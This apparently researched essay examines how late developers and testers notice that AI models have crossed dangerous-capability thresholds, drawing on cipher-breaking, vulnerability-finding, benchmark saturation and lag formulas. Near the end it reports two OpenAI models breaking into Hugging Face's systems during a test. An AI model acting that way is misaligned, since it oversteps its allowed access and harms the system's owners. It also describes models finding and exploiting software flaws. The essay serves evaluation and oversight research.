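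Jones and colleagues applied the same method to the standing instructions that businesses give a model, such as an instruction to act as a health assistant with a certain personality. They forecast how likely the model would be to choose a power-seeking or self-protecting answer to a multiple-choice question under the worst of these instructions. The average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the bell curve. The researchers acknowledged that a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does when it can act freely.

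The forecasts covered use up to about a thousand times larger than the test. The test prompts and the prompts simulating real use came from the same source, whereas real attackers adapt their prompts to the model. The method also requires the developer to choose a behaviour in advance and be able to recognize it, so it cannot forecast an ability that nobody has thought to measure.

### A sentence and a chess notation

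In May 2022, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that adding "Let's think step by step" before the answer raised the score of a version of GPT-3 on a set of arithmetic word problems from 18 to 79 percent. Other researchers had already achieved similar gains by showing models worked examples, but this method needed none. OpenAI had released that version in March, about ten weeks earlier, and any user could have added the sentence from the first day.

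Users discovered another OpenAI model's chess ability faster. OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a text-completion model, in September 2023, and within days users found that it could play at roughly the level of a strong club player. They gave it the moves so far in standard chess notation, and the model continued the record. A chess player would naturally try this, but a tester who asked for a move in ordinary conversation could have concluded that OpenAI's models played badly.

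### The ciphers of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September 2026 and planned to open it to paying subscribers over the following days, according to *GPT‑6 Astra* (Willison, 2026). On 15 September a user named Carter Leffer wrote to Frode Weierud, who runs a website with unsolved messages from Enigma, the German cipher machine of the Second World War. Leffer had asked Astra to try to break any of them.

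*The MVUEH Break* (Weierud, 2026) describes what the model did without further help. It picked an 82-letter army message from July 1941 that people had been trying to break since 2005. It suspected that the text resembled another message from the same day, solved in 2017, and guessed that the place name Rosenow appeared twice in a row. It then wrote programs to simulate an Enigma machine and search for settings that fitted the guess. Weierud confirmed the solution and thought that earlier attempts might have failed because the published copy contained errors and one of the machine's wheels had made a rare turn partway through the message.

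On 20 September, somebody used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to help break a second Enigma message, 63 letters long. Weierud reported this in a comment on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog post *GPT-6 Astra Breaks an Old Enigma Message* (Schneier, 2026), and said that the first break had inspired it. Anthropic had released Opus 5 on 24 July, according to *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5* (Forlini, 2026). For 58 days, users apparently had a model that could help break such a message, but the break came only after success with another company's model had shown that it was worth trying.

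Other solutions followed quickly. On 17 September a blogger published *GPT-6 Astra Solves a WWI German Radio Cipher* (prinz, 2026), about messages from a well-known list of 50 unsolved ciphers. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) reports that Carter Church, a 27-year-old AI engineer, took six hours to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals using Astra. Satoshi Tomokiyo, a patent engineer who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said in mid-October that people had used AI to solve most of the ciphers on the list since mid-September.

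It is hard to tell how much of this was new ability. Church said that AI mostly brings "persistence". He explained that traditional methods work on many old ciphers, but they take a lot of labour and historians have more important problems. If nobody had seriously tried a cipher for decades, its solution in September is weak evidence that an earlier model could not have solved it.

Geby Jaff of Vals AI, a company that tests models, had spent months trying to get a model to solve an important unsolved cipher. *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich* (Jaff, 2026) reports that no earlier leading model had produced a verified solution to one. Fable 5.1 then took 44 minutes to solve a puzzle that the Scottish writer Thomas Urquhart had printed in 1653. The puzzle was two lines of 32 numbers, and the same book contained 32 numbered wishes. Each number pointed to a word in the corresponding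 wish, and the first letters of those words spelled a rhyming prayer for Charles II. Jaff published the result on 31 August, the day before Anthropic launched the model, according to *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), so an outside tester found the ability before the public could use the model.

The months of failure suggest that Fable 5.1 could do something its predecessors could not. But Jaff thought that other models might well have solved this cipher, and that Fable 5.1's real strength was noticing that it was easier than most. Researchers could check by giving the same 64 numbers to an older model without web access, since the answer is now online. The historian Benjamin Breen was firmer about the wider field, arguing in *AI labs need to start funding historical research* (2026) that historians working with the latest models could make numerous advances, which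 had not been true a year earlier.

Solving the Enigma message harmed nobody, but some of the skills involved are also useful for breaking into computers. Astra chose a promising target, wrote its own tools and kept going after many approaches had failed. A developer that read about this could learn something about its model that a standard cybersecurity exercise might not have shown, because the target in such an exercise is already chosen.

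### What AISLE gave its models in advance

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it presented several software flaws the model had found. One had been in the operating system FreeBSD for 17 years, and another had been in OpenBSD, a related system, for 27. By 9 April, AISLE, a company that runs an AI system for finding and repairing such flaws, had published tests suggesting much weaker models could recognize some of them.

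Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that all eight models in the FreeBSD test found the flaw. OpenAI had released the smallest, gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025, and it cost 11 cents per million tokens. Only one of eight models, the larger gpt-oss-120b, fully explained the harder OpenBSD flaw, and another labeled the code secure.

However, AISLE had already done the searching. Its staff cut the faulty function out of the operating system and gave it to the models. In the FreeBSD test, they also told the models that the function handled login credentials from the network and that a length value came from the incoming data. Some prompts included stronger hints, such as a suggestion to consider what happens when a number grows too large and wraps around. A reader in the forum discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared Mythos Preview's task to finding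 a needle in a haystack and AISLE's test to telling a needle from a single straw.

Another critic gave gpt-oss-20b the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a flaw. AISLE then ran six models three times each on both versions. The models found the real flaw in all 18 runs on the unrepaired code, but they also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code.

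False alarms matter much more in a search of a whole program. Suppose an operating system has 10,000 functions worth checking and one contains a serious flaw. A model that flagged the flawed function and two-thirds of the sound ones would produce about 6,700 reports, only one of them correct. The repaired function was probably an unusually hard test, since it still looked much like the faulty one. But even with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, someone would have to pick out the real flaw from about 100 wrong reports.

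Fort acknowledged that the tests did not show small models finding and exploiting such a flaw on their own. He argued that well-designed software can pick out suspicious functions, supply the context and check the answers, so the model does not have to do everything. The tests show that models available months before Mythos Preview could recognize at least one serious flaw if someone pointed them to the right place. They provide less evidence that the models could build attacks. AISLE asked the models how to fit a long attack into the small space that the FreeBSD flaw allowed. None of them found Mythos Preview's method, and AISLE did not test the alternatives they suggested.

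AISLE's record on real software is better evidence. Fort writes that since mid-2025 AISLE's system had found 15 previously unknown vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, including all 12 fixed in one security release. It had also found five in curl, a common tool for transferring data over the internet. In a later post, *“Mythos” at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort adds that the system found three more in FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished scanning it. The company has a commercial interest in claiming that the surrounding system matters more than the model. Still, these were unknown flaws in complete programs, and AISLE began finding them well before April 2026. By then a model combined with specialist software and expert staff could already find serious flaws. The record does not show that an ordinary user with the same model could have done so.

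### What the curl developers saw

The maintainers of curl saw the same change in the reports they receive from anyone who thinks they have found a flaw. For a long time, AI-written reports were so bad that the project closed its reward scheme. In *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, dates the arrival of "high quality chaos" to around March 2026. That was before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so people were probably getting good results with models already on sale.

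The curl project received its first report from Mythos Preview on 6 May. *Mythos Finds a Curl Vulnerability* (2026) says the scan covered 178,000 lines of code and that the report described curl as one of the most heavily audited programs of its kind. The scan found one real, low-severity vulnerability. Stenberg concluded that this set-up was no better at finding problems than earlier tools. In June, Epoch AI interpreted the result as a sign that earlier AI tools had already found everything in curl that Mythos Preview could have found.

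That reading has not held up well. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg (2026) announced that the 14 October release would fix 22 vulnerabilities, one serious enough to bring the release forward by a few weeks. On 5 November, an automated scanner from Anthropic sent the project 45 more claimed vulnerabilities, rating one as medium severity and 44 as low. Stenberg thought somebody else would probably have found and reported them if the project had not asked for the scan, since many people now have capable models and the software to run them.

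The developers still had to check the 45 claims, so that count is not directly comparable with the one confirmed flaw from May. Even so, the May scan was poor evidence that few flaws remained. By November the searchers might have had better models, better scanning software or larger budgets, and they may have used a looser definition of a vulnerability.

### Old ability, new tools or more money

If somebody discovers a model's ability months after release, the model may have had it all along, a new tool may have added it, or somebody may have spent more money looking for it. Researchers can often find out which by retesting the original model, first with the tools and budget that were usual at release. If it fails, they can add the new tools at the same budget, then raise the budget while keeping the tools fixed.

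The date of the crossing depends on what users needed to bring out the capability. If the set-up available at release was enough, the model crossed the threshold before its release, and the detection lag includes the whole period since then. Kojima's sentence and the chess notation are clear examples, because users changed only what they typed. If the model needed a tool that nobody had built at the time, as GPT-4 Turbo may have done before Project Zero improved its supporting software, it crossed the threshold when the tool was built. If users only needed to spend more money, the date depends on how much the policy assumes an attacker can spend.

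Anthropic's work on encryption shows that a large budget can uncover more of what a model can do. At its launch, Mythos Preview could find mistakes in how programmers had implemented encryption. By late July, Anthropic had used it to find mathematical weaknesses in the encryption methods themselves, which is much harder. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, reports that the company spent $100,000 on tokens and told the model not to settle for easy findings. One of the weaknesses was in HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), from a blog on cryptography, points out that nobody had deployed HAWK and that breaking it would still take an impractical amount of computing. The model may have been able to find these weaknesses in April, but few users would have paid $100,000 to test that.

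Counts of discoveries are especially hard to interpret because they also depend on how hard people search. Epoch AI found that 21 large organisations reported 142 percent more serious vulnerabilities in April 2026 than their average for 2025, and 262 percent more, or about 3.6 times as many, in May. But Anthropic had also promised its partners up to $100 million in free use of its models. If the organisations searched 3.6 times as hard in May, they could have found that many flaws even if the new model was no better than the old ones.

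The table gives the time from each model's release to the first report of what it could do.

| Model | Release | Ability | First report | Lag from release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A version of GPT-3 | March 2022 | Arithmetic with step-by-step prompting | May 2022 | About 10 weeks |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | September 2023 | Chess at club level | September 2023 | Days |
| gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 | Recognizing the FreeBSD flaw when shown the function | April 2026 | About 8 months |
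| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026, to selected organisations | Finding mathematical weaknesses in encryption methods | Late July 2026 | About 16 weeks |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | Helping to break an Enigma message | 20 September 2026 | 58 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026, to selected organisations | Breaking an Enigma message alone | 15 September 2026 | 12 days |

If a model already had the ability at release, the true detection lag is longer than the table shows. The newest models have short lags partly because they are new. As of early December 2026, GPT-6 Astra has been out for three months, so nobody can yet have observed a one-year lag for it.

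Most of the people who made these discoveries also wanted others to know about them. Within two weeks of Astra's release, Leffer wrote to an expert to have the solution checked. Someone who found a way to use the model for crime would have good reason to keep it secret, and the developer might learn of it only after an attack.

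## How long a testing programme takes to notice a crossing

Users discover abilities by chance, but an organisation that tests models on a schedule can estimate in advance how late it is likely to notice a crossing. The estimate depends on how often it tests, how reliably its tests reveal the ability and how long the results take.

### A formula for the average lag

Suppose testers start a new round of tests every T months. If a model has the ability, each round reveals it with probability d, and a round takes E months from start to result. If a model crosses the threshold at a random moment between two rounds, the next round starts T/2 months later on average. Each time the testers miss the ability, they lose another T months. If every round has the same chance of success regardless of the earlier ones, the average number of misses is 1/d − 1. So the average time from crossing to result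 is:

mean lag = T/2 + T(1/d − 1) + E

If testing rounds run every three months, take half a month each and have a 60 percent chance of detecting the crossing, the mean lag is 1.5 + 2 + 0.5 = 4 months. The three terms are the wait for the next round, the delay from rounds that miss the crossing, and the time to complete the round that detects it. Any time a committee spends deciding whether to accept the result adds to this lag.

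| Months between rounds (T) | Chance of detection (d) | Months per round (E) | Mean lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 9.0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 3.6 |

In this example, getting results faster shortens the lag very little, while doubling the chance of detection from 0.3 to 0.6 shortens the average lag by five months. Some lags are still much longer than the average. Even with a 0.6 chance of detection in each round, about one crossing in sixteen goes unnoticed for three rounds in a row, which makes the lag more than nine months.

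The formula assumes that crossings fall at random between rounds and that the rounds are independent. Developers often test just before a release, so the formula can overstate or understate the lag. The second assumption is more worrying, because testers who fail to detect an ability once will probably fail again with the same method. Suppose that half of all dangerous abilities are easy to detect (d = 0.9) and half are hard (d = 0.3). The average chance of detection is still 0.6, but the mean lag rises from 4 months to 5.7. If none of the tests could reveal a particular ability, testers would never notice that crossing, however often they tested.

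A round of testing usually takes at least one to two weeks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR's staff first set up access to the model, learn how it behaves and choose a scaffold using a small set of practice tasks. They then launch about 1,000 runs. In theory the runs take about a day, but the software breaks, some tasks need repair, and people have to check whether the model cheated.

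The public waits longer for the result. METR measured seven models released between 18 November 2025 and 5 March 2026, by Epoch AI's dates, and added them to its page 15 to 77 days after release, with a median of 36. It published its figure for OpenAI's o3 the day the model was released in April 2025, which shows that early access can remove the wait. METR also skips some models for lack of capacity. When it updated the page in May 2026, it had no figure for GPT-5.5.

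### Tests at different levels of danger

The formula uses a single chance of detection, but an ability is usually easier to reveal once a model is well past the threshold. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) accounts for this. It puts danger on a single scale, y, with tests spread along it. A test never detects an ability that the model lacks. Below the model's true level, testers detect abilities at a rate r(y), called the test sensitivity. Testers estimate the model's danger as the highest level that any test has shown.

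If the sensitivity r is constant, the chance that testers have not yet noticed a crossing is exp(−r × (y − y\*)), where y\* is the threshold and y is the model's true level. This chance shrinks as the model improves, because the model can pass more of the tests above the threshold. If the sensitivity varies, r × (y − y\*) is replaced by the area under the sensitivity curve between the threshold and the model's level.

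In their main example the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is 5, and models gain one unit per time step. One testing programme is four times as sensitive as the other. Sensitivities of 2 and 0.5 per unit reproduce the published results:

| Testing programme | Expected lag in steps, if detected | Chance of missing the crossing entirely |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 2 throughout | 0.5 | Almost none |
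| Sensitivity 0.5 throughout | 1.5 | Just under 10% |
| Sensitivity 2, falling to 0.1 above level 6 | Just under 0.5 | About 10% |
| Sensitivity 0.5, falling to 0.1 above level 6 | 1.27 | About 40% |

When the weaker programme loses most of its tests above level 6, its expected lag falls from 1.5 steps to 1.27, although it has become much worse. The average counts only the crossings that testers detected, and the programme now misses most of the crossings it would have detected late. Anyone who collects lags from real cases faces the same problem.

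The position of the tests matters as well as their number. When Bova and colleagues moved most of the testing effort above level 6, leaving little just past the threshold, the expected lag grew by about one step. When they instead raised the threshold beyond the point where testing dropped off, both programmes missed more than 80 percent of crossings. They recommend dividing a fixed budget between tests near the level of current models, which show how fast models are approaching the threshold, and tests for more severe abilities, which limit the delay in noticing a crossing.

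In another simulation, a developer spends generously on new tests at first, then cuts back under pressure from competitors. Its estimates are accurate for a while because models are still within the range of the early tests, but they become badly wrong just past the threshold. An observer who judged the programme by its record up to then would have trusted its estimates just as they stopped being accurate.

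These lags are in units of AI progress, so converting them to months requires guessing how fast models improve. Bova and colleagues also assumed that tests never give false alarms. They considered fitting the model to published tests by METR and Apollo Research, but concluded that such results did not yield a sensitivity. The figures show how the parts of a testing programme interact, but they are not estimates of any real developer's lag.

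### What testers drop when money is short

Bova (2025), in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, replaced the abstract scale of danger with METR's data on time horizons. The simulation introduces a new model every three months from 2025 to 2030. Each model's time horizon follows the trend in METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which found that time horizons doubled about every seven months. A model's chance of success falls along an S-shaped curve as tasks get longer.

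Bova estimated from the same data that doubling the length of a task roughly doubles the cost of having a model attempt it. A full evaluation ranges from tasks the model completes 90 percent of the time to tasks it completes 10 percent of the time. When testers cannot afford all of it, they drop the longest tasks first.

Suppose a full evaluation runs from one-hour tasks to 256-hour tasks, with the same number of tasks in each doubling of length. About half the budget is spent on tasks longer than 128 hours. Testers with half that budget therefore have to stop at about 128 hours, and testers with a tenth of it have to stop at about 26 hours.

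Bova set the capability threshold at a time horizon of 2²⁰ seconds, about 12 days of uninterrupted work, and compared two ways of scoring the results. One is METR's curve-fitting method. The other imitates common practice by adding up the percentage of tasks solved at each difficulty level, giving harder levels more weight. A model exactly at the threshold would score about 62.5 on a full evaluation, so Bova used that as the pass mark.

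With curve fitting, the chance of detection rose steeply around the threshold even after large budget cuts. The weighted score worked well only with close to a full budget. With less money, testers noticed the crossing late and were increasingly likely not to notice it at all by 2030. Dropping the hardest tasks lowers the highest weighted score a model can reach, because it earns no points for tasks it isn't given. Testers who fit a curve can extend it beyond the longest task they could afford.

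The comparison favours curve fitting somewhat, because the simulated models followed exactly the kind of curve that METR's method fits. Real models follow it less closely. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling of length. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Testers who extend a curve from short tasks to a 12-day threshold could put the crossing in the wrong place.

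The assumed pace of progress is also out of date. METR (2026) reported in January that time horizons on an enlarged set of tasks had doubled every 89 days since 2024. The original paper put the horizon of OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, at about 110 minutes. From there, models would reach Bova's threshold by about July 2029 if horizons doubled every seven months, as Bova assumed, but by about January 2027 if they doubled every 89 days. A developer that tests every three months would also see horizons double between rounds, instead of growing by less than half a doubling.

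### Tests that have become too easy

Saturation makes a crossing harder to detect because testers can no longer tell a model just below the threshold from one far above it. Suppose two models solve 97 and 99 percent of the tasks in a set of 40. On average they differ by less than one task, which chance could easily hide. If each model's odds of success were about 150 times worse on a harder set, they would solve 18 and 40 percent of it.

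GPT-5.5 looked about as good as Claude Mythos Preview until researchers released ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which are harder tests of building exploits, partly because earlier benchmarks were saturated. According to Epoch AI, every benchmark for finding weaknesses in source code was still saturated in June 2026.

A test can also be saturated at a score well below 100 percent. ExploitGym has 898 real software vulnerabilities, but its developers estimated that only 60 to 70 percent of them could be exploited in the way the test requires. Epoch AI therefore treated 65 percent as a perfect score. An AI developer unaware of this would see its model score 60 percent and think the test could still measure large improvements.

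METR's measurements of time horizons ran into the same problem during 2026. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, and by February METR (2026) described even the enlarged set as nearly saturated. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that METR, where Cotra works, had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At a doubling every 89 days, the two ends of that interval are almost eleven months of progress apart. This measurement could not have shown whether the model had crossed a policy threshold set at a 24-hour horizon.

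On 8 May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. It released an update with much longer tasks on 20 November, 196 days later. A developer that relied on METR's figures for a threshold above 16 hours would have had to find other evidence or wait for the update, adding to its delay in noticing a crossing.

The longer tasks have not fully solved the problem. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in METR's account of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities involved in AI research were also getting harder to measure. Some of the new tasks are open-ended, so people have to judge the results, which can slow each round of testing. One such task was to design a new test of AI ability, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's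 Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some developers also survey their own staff when tests become saturated.

Even within the reliable range, time horizons are better for measuring the pace of progress than for dating a crossing. In March, METR (2026) estimated that allowing for errors in the human completion times might lower the best models' horizons by about 30 percent, though it could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60 percent. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a re-analysis on LessWrong, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent however it treated the human times. But if the people METR hired were systematically faster or slower than is typical, all the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At 89 days per doubling, that would shift the estimated date of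 a crossing by about three and a half months.

### Testing a model before it is finished

Another reason GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview looked close is that some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview. If that version was level with GPT-5.5, Epoch AI's estimates imply that the remaining development added roughly four months' worth of ordinary progress, though those estimates are uncertain. On 8 May, a month after partners had received the stronger version, METR published a time horizon for Mythos Preview that also came from the early version.

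The lag formula counts any further training after a test as a new opportunity to cross the threshold. Suppose a developer tests a model on 1 February, continues training it until 15 March and releases it on 7 April. If the model gains a dangerous ability on 1 March, the February test could not have revealed it, however good the test was. Unless the developer tests the finished version before release, the public will have the model before the next round of tests. A short retest could concentrate on the tasks that the early version came closest to completing. Published results should state which version was tested, since the early and finished versions usually share a name.

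### Quick detection and false alarms

Testing more often shortens the lag but makes false alarms more likely. Suppose a model is below the threshold and each round of testing has a 2 percent chance of wrongly indicating that it has crossed, for example because the model saw some of the answers in training. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 8 percent with four rounds and about 22 percent with monthly rounds.

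The developer could repeat every positive test and accept the finding only if the repeat is positive too. That would reduce false alarms to 1 in 2,500 rounds, if the errors are independent. But with a 60 percent chance of detection per test, both tests would detect a real crossing only 36 percent of the time. If each repeat takes another half month and the developer waits for the next quarterly test after a negative repeat, the mean lag rises from 4 months to almost 8.

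A testing programme would do better to follow each alarm with three repeats at once and accept the finding if any is positive. The mean lag is then about 4.8 months, and about 1 round in 850 produces a false alarm. The extra tests cost money only when there is an alarm. The US Air Force did something similar in 1949, when it followed up each radioactive filter with more flights and two laboratories.

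Developers also need to notice when the pace of progress changes, because a faster pace brings every threshold closer. One result above the trend may be chance, so a statistician would add up the evidence over time. One simple rule is CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), which factories have long used to notice when a machine drifts out of adjustment.

A developer first picks an allowance k, halfway between the normal quarterly gain and the faster gain it wants to detect. Each quarter it adds the latest gain to a running total and subtracts k, resetting the total to zero if it falls below zero. When the total passes a chosen alarm level h, the developer concludes that the pace has changed. With a lower alarm level, the developer detects a change sooner but gets more false alarms.

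### When the speed-up of 2024 became visible

In December 2025, Epoch AI reported that progress on its Capabilities Index had sped up by 90 percent in April 2024. It also found a 40 percent acceleration in METR's time horizons, which it dated to October 2024. If the April 2024 date is right, recognition took about 20 months, although METR's original paper had suggested in March 2025 that its own trend might have accelerated in 2024.

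CUSUM can show how much sooner somebody might have noticed. In a later analysis, Epoch AI estimated that scores rose 6 points a year for ordinary models and 14 for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Those rates equal 1.5 and 3.5 points a quarter, so the allowance is 2.5, midway between the two. The table applies CUSUM to the best score at the end of each quarter. The first gain comes from Epoch AI's earlier list of scores and the rest from the later one.

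| Quarter ending | Gain in best score | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 7.2 | 4.7 |
| June 2023 | 0 | 2.2 |
| September 2023 | 0 | 0 |
| December 2023 | 0 | 0 |
| March 2024 | 0.3 | 0 |
| June 2024 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| September 2024 | 6.6 | 5.1 |
| December 2024 | 6.0 | 8.7 |
| March 2025 | 2.0 | 8.1 |
| June 2025 | 2.9 | 8.5 |
| September 2025 | 2.5 | 8.5 |
| December 2025 | 5.1 | 11.1 |

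An alarm level of 4 would have detected the change by the end of September 2024, but it would have given a false alarm in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. The best score hardly moved for a year after that release. A level of 8 would have avoided the false alarm and detected the change in December 2024, a year before Epoch AI published. A level of 10 would have delayed the alarm until December 2025.

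This exercise makes detecting the change look easier than it was. It uses rates that Epoch AI worked out afterwards and scores that it calculated in 2026, partly from tests that did not exist in 2024. The change was also unusually visible because the first reasoning models brought a large one-off gain, which made the running total reach 8 sooner. If the pace had instead gone from 1.5 points a quarter to a steady 3.5, the total would have grown by one point a quarter and taken two years to reach 8.

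That one-off gain is also why the date of the change is in dispute. Epoch AI's later analysis fits one line to ordinary models and another to reasoning models, starting with OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview in September 2024, instead of looking for a break in a single trend. Counting from then, the lag until December 2025 was 15 months, not 20. Part of the difference may come from how Epoch AI recorded Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Its earlier list gave the model a score of 132 and dated it to May 2024. The later list gives almost the same score to a version from September and only 127 to the one from May. Dating a high score to May instead of September would tend to make the speed-up seem earlier.

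Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight possible curves to earlier data and compared how well each predicted later scores. It found that progress had sped up on three of four measures: the Capabilities Index, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best, and the reasoning line was two to three times as steep. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, and a smooth acceleration has no particular starting date.

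The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models five attempts to write working code without outside tools. Epoch AI suggested that developers had not trained models for such restricted conditions, and noted that there was only about a year of data from before reasoning models. It also warned that the other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and developers have concentrated their training.

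The speed-up may also be partly an artefact of how researchers measure progress. Many of the tests released around 2024 covered mathematics, code and multi-step reasoning, which the new models were good at. If newer tests separate strong models more sharply than older ones did, an index that combines them can accelerate even when ability grows steadily. METR's measure similarly combines short, simple tasks with longer ones that need many correct steps, so both trends could have accelerated for the same reason. Their agreement would then be weaker evidence than it seems.

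Two findings partly support this objection. When METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, although the models were the same. Fithian's result also means that steady progress would look like a burst as models moved from two-minute tasks to 30-minute ones. Neither shows that the whole acceleration is an artefact, and a doubling of the pace is a large effect to attribute to measurement alone. Researchers could test the objection by running models from before and after 2024 on one fixed set of tasks that is neither too easy nor too hard for any of them, but this is difficult because the models' abilities vary so widely.

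### When the threshold is a change of pace

At least one policy defines a threshold by the pace of AI progress, so noticing the change of pace means noticing the crossing. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes this threshold, which Anthropic adopted in July 2026. A model crosses it when Anthropic observes or expects progress in AI capabilities at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause.

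METR spent months investigating the pace of progress at Anthropic and published its findings on 5 November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the main estimate in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" means recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI). Capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, and AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase. If the change began in October 2025, the public learned of it 13 months later. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the estimate.

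The smaller a speed-up, the longer it takes to detect. Epoch AI's score for Claude Fable 5 has a margin of error of about 3.2 points. If the usual pace is 14 points a year, doubling it would lift the best score 3.2 points above the old trend in less than three months. A 30 percent increase would take about nine months. Both waits are longer in practice because developers release models at irregular intervals.

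Cotra concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. METR's central estimate fits that conclusion, but its interval for the speed-up runs from about 1.3 to 3 times, so the true figure could be well below a doubling.

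## How developers decide and announce that a threshold has been crossed

When an estimate is as uncertain as METR's, a developer can wait for better evidence, or it can treat the threshold as crossed because it cannot rule that out. Anthropic and OpenAI both chose the second option, called precautionary classification, for biology in 2025. They handled similar decisions about cybersecurity and AI research less consistently in 2026.

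### Treating a model as over the threshold

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 together in May 2025. Its policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. ASL-2 covers basic measures, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests. ASL-3 adds real-time filters for help with chemical and biological weapons, and stronger protection against theft. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February, the company applied ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4 because, after seeing the model's test results, it was "no longer comfortable ruling out the need for ASL-3 safeguards". It could still rule out that need for Sonnet 4, which stayed at ASL-2.

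OpenAI did much the same in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and operate a computer. It treated the system as High in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice make a weapon. In June 2025, as its models approached the High level, OpenAI had already described the safeguards and tests it was working on, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

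Precautionary classification can make the detection lag less dangerous without shortening it. The public used Heron, the invented model, for 61 days without the required safeguards. By 12 April, Heron's developer no longer had a test that could show the model was below the threshold. Under precautionary classification, the developer would have had to add the safeguards before the release on 1 May. It would still have recognized the crossing on 1 July, but the safeguards would already have been working for two months.

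The rule also changes what a developer gains from weak testing. Poor tests save a developer money if safeguards start only when a test finds the dangerous ability, but cost it money if safeguards start when it can no longer show that the ability is absent. This works only if somebody holds the developer to a fixed standard of proof. Otherwise, the developer could accept weaker and weaker evidence that a model is safe.

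The main drawback is that some models get safeguards they don't need. OpenAI warned that its checks on Astra would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work by people defending computer systems. Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its filters for chemical and biological weapons, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

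### OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity

In July 2026, two OpenAI models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. OpenAI had classified GPT-5.6 Sol as High in cybersecurity. Several outside experts thought the incident showed Critical ability (Nolan, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …*, *Fortune*, 25 July 2026).

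A model reaches the Critical level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. Tyler Johnson, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought that on a plain reading the models had reached this level. But he noted that the flaws in this case might not have included the most severe kind.

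Johnson's doubt affects only the first condition, because severity is not part of the second. OpenAI could still have argued that Hugging Face was not a well-defended target, or that the attack was not new in the relevant sense. When Nolan asked whether the models had met the Critical standard, a spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report after a review.

OpenAI's next announcements concerned Astra, which had not taken part in the breach.

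| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the breach |
| 25 July | *Fortune* reports that outside experts think the models may have reached Critical |
| 6 August | OpenAI concludes that it cannot rule out Critical for Astra |
| 7 August | OpenAI publishes that conclusion |
| 1 September | OpenAI confirms that Astra is Critical |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases Astra |

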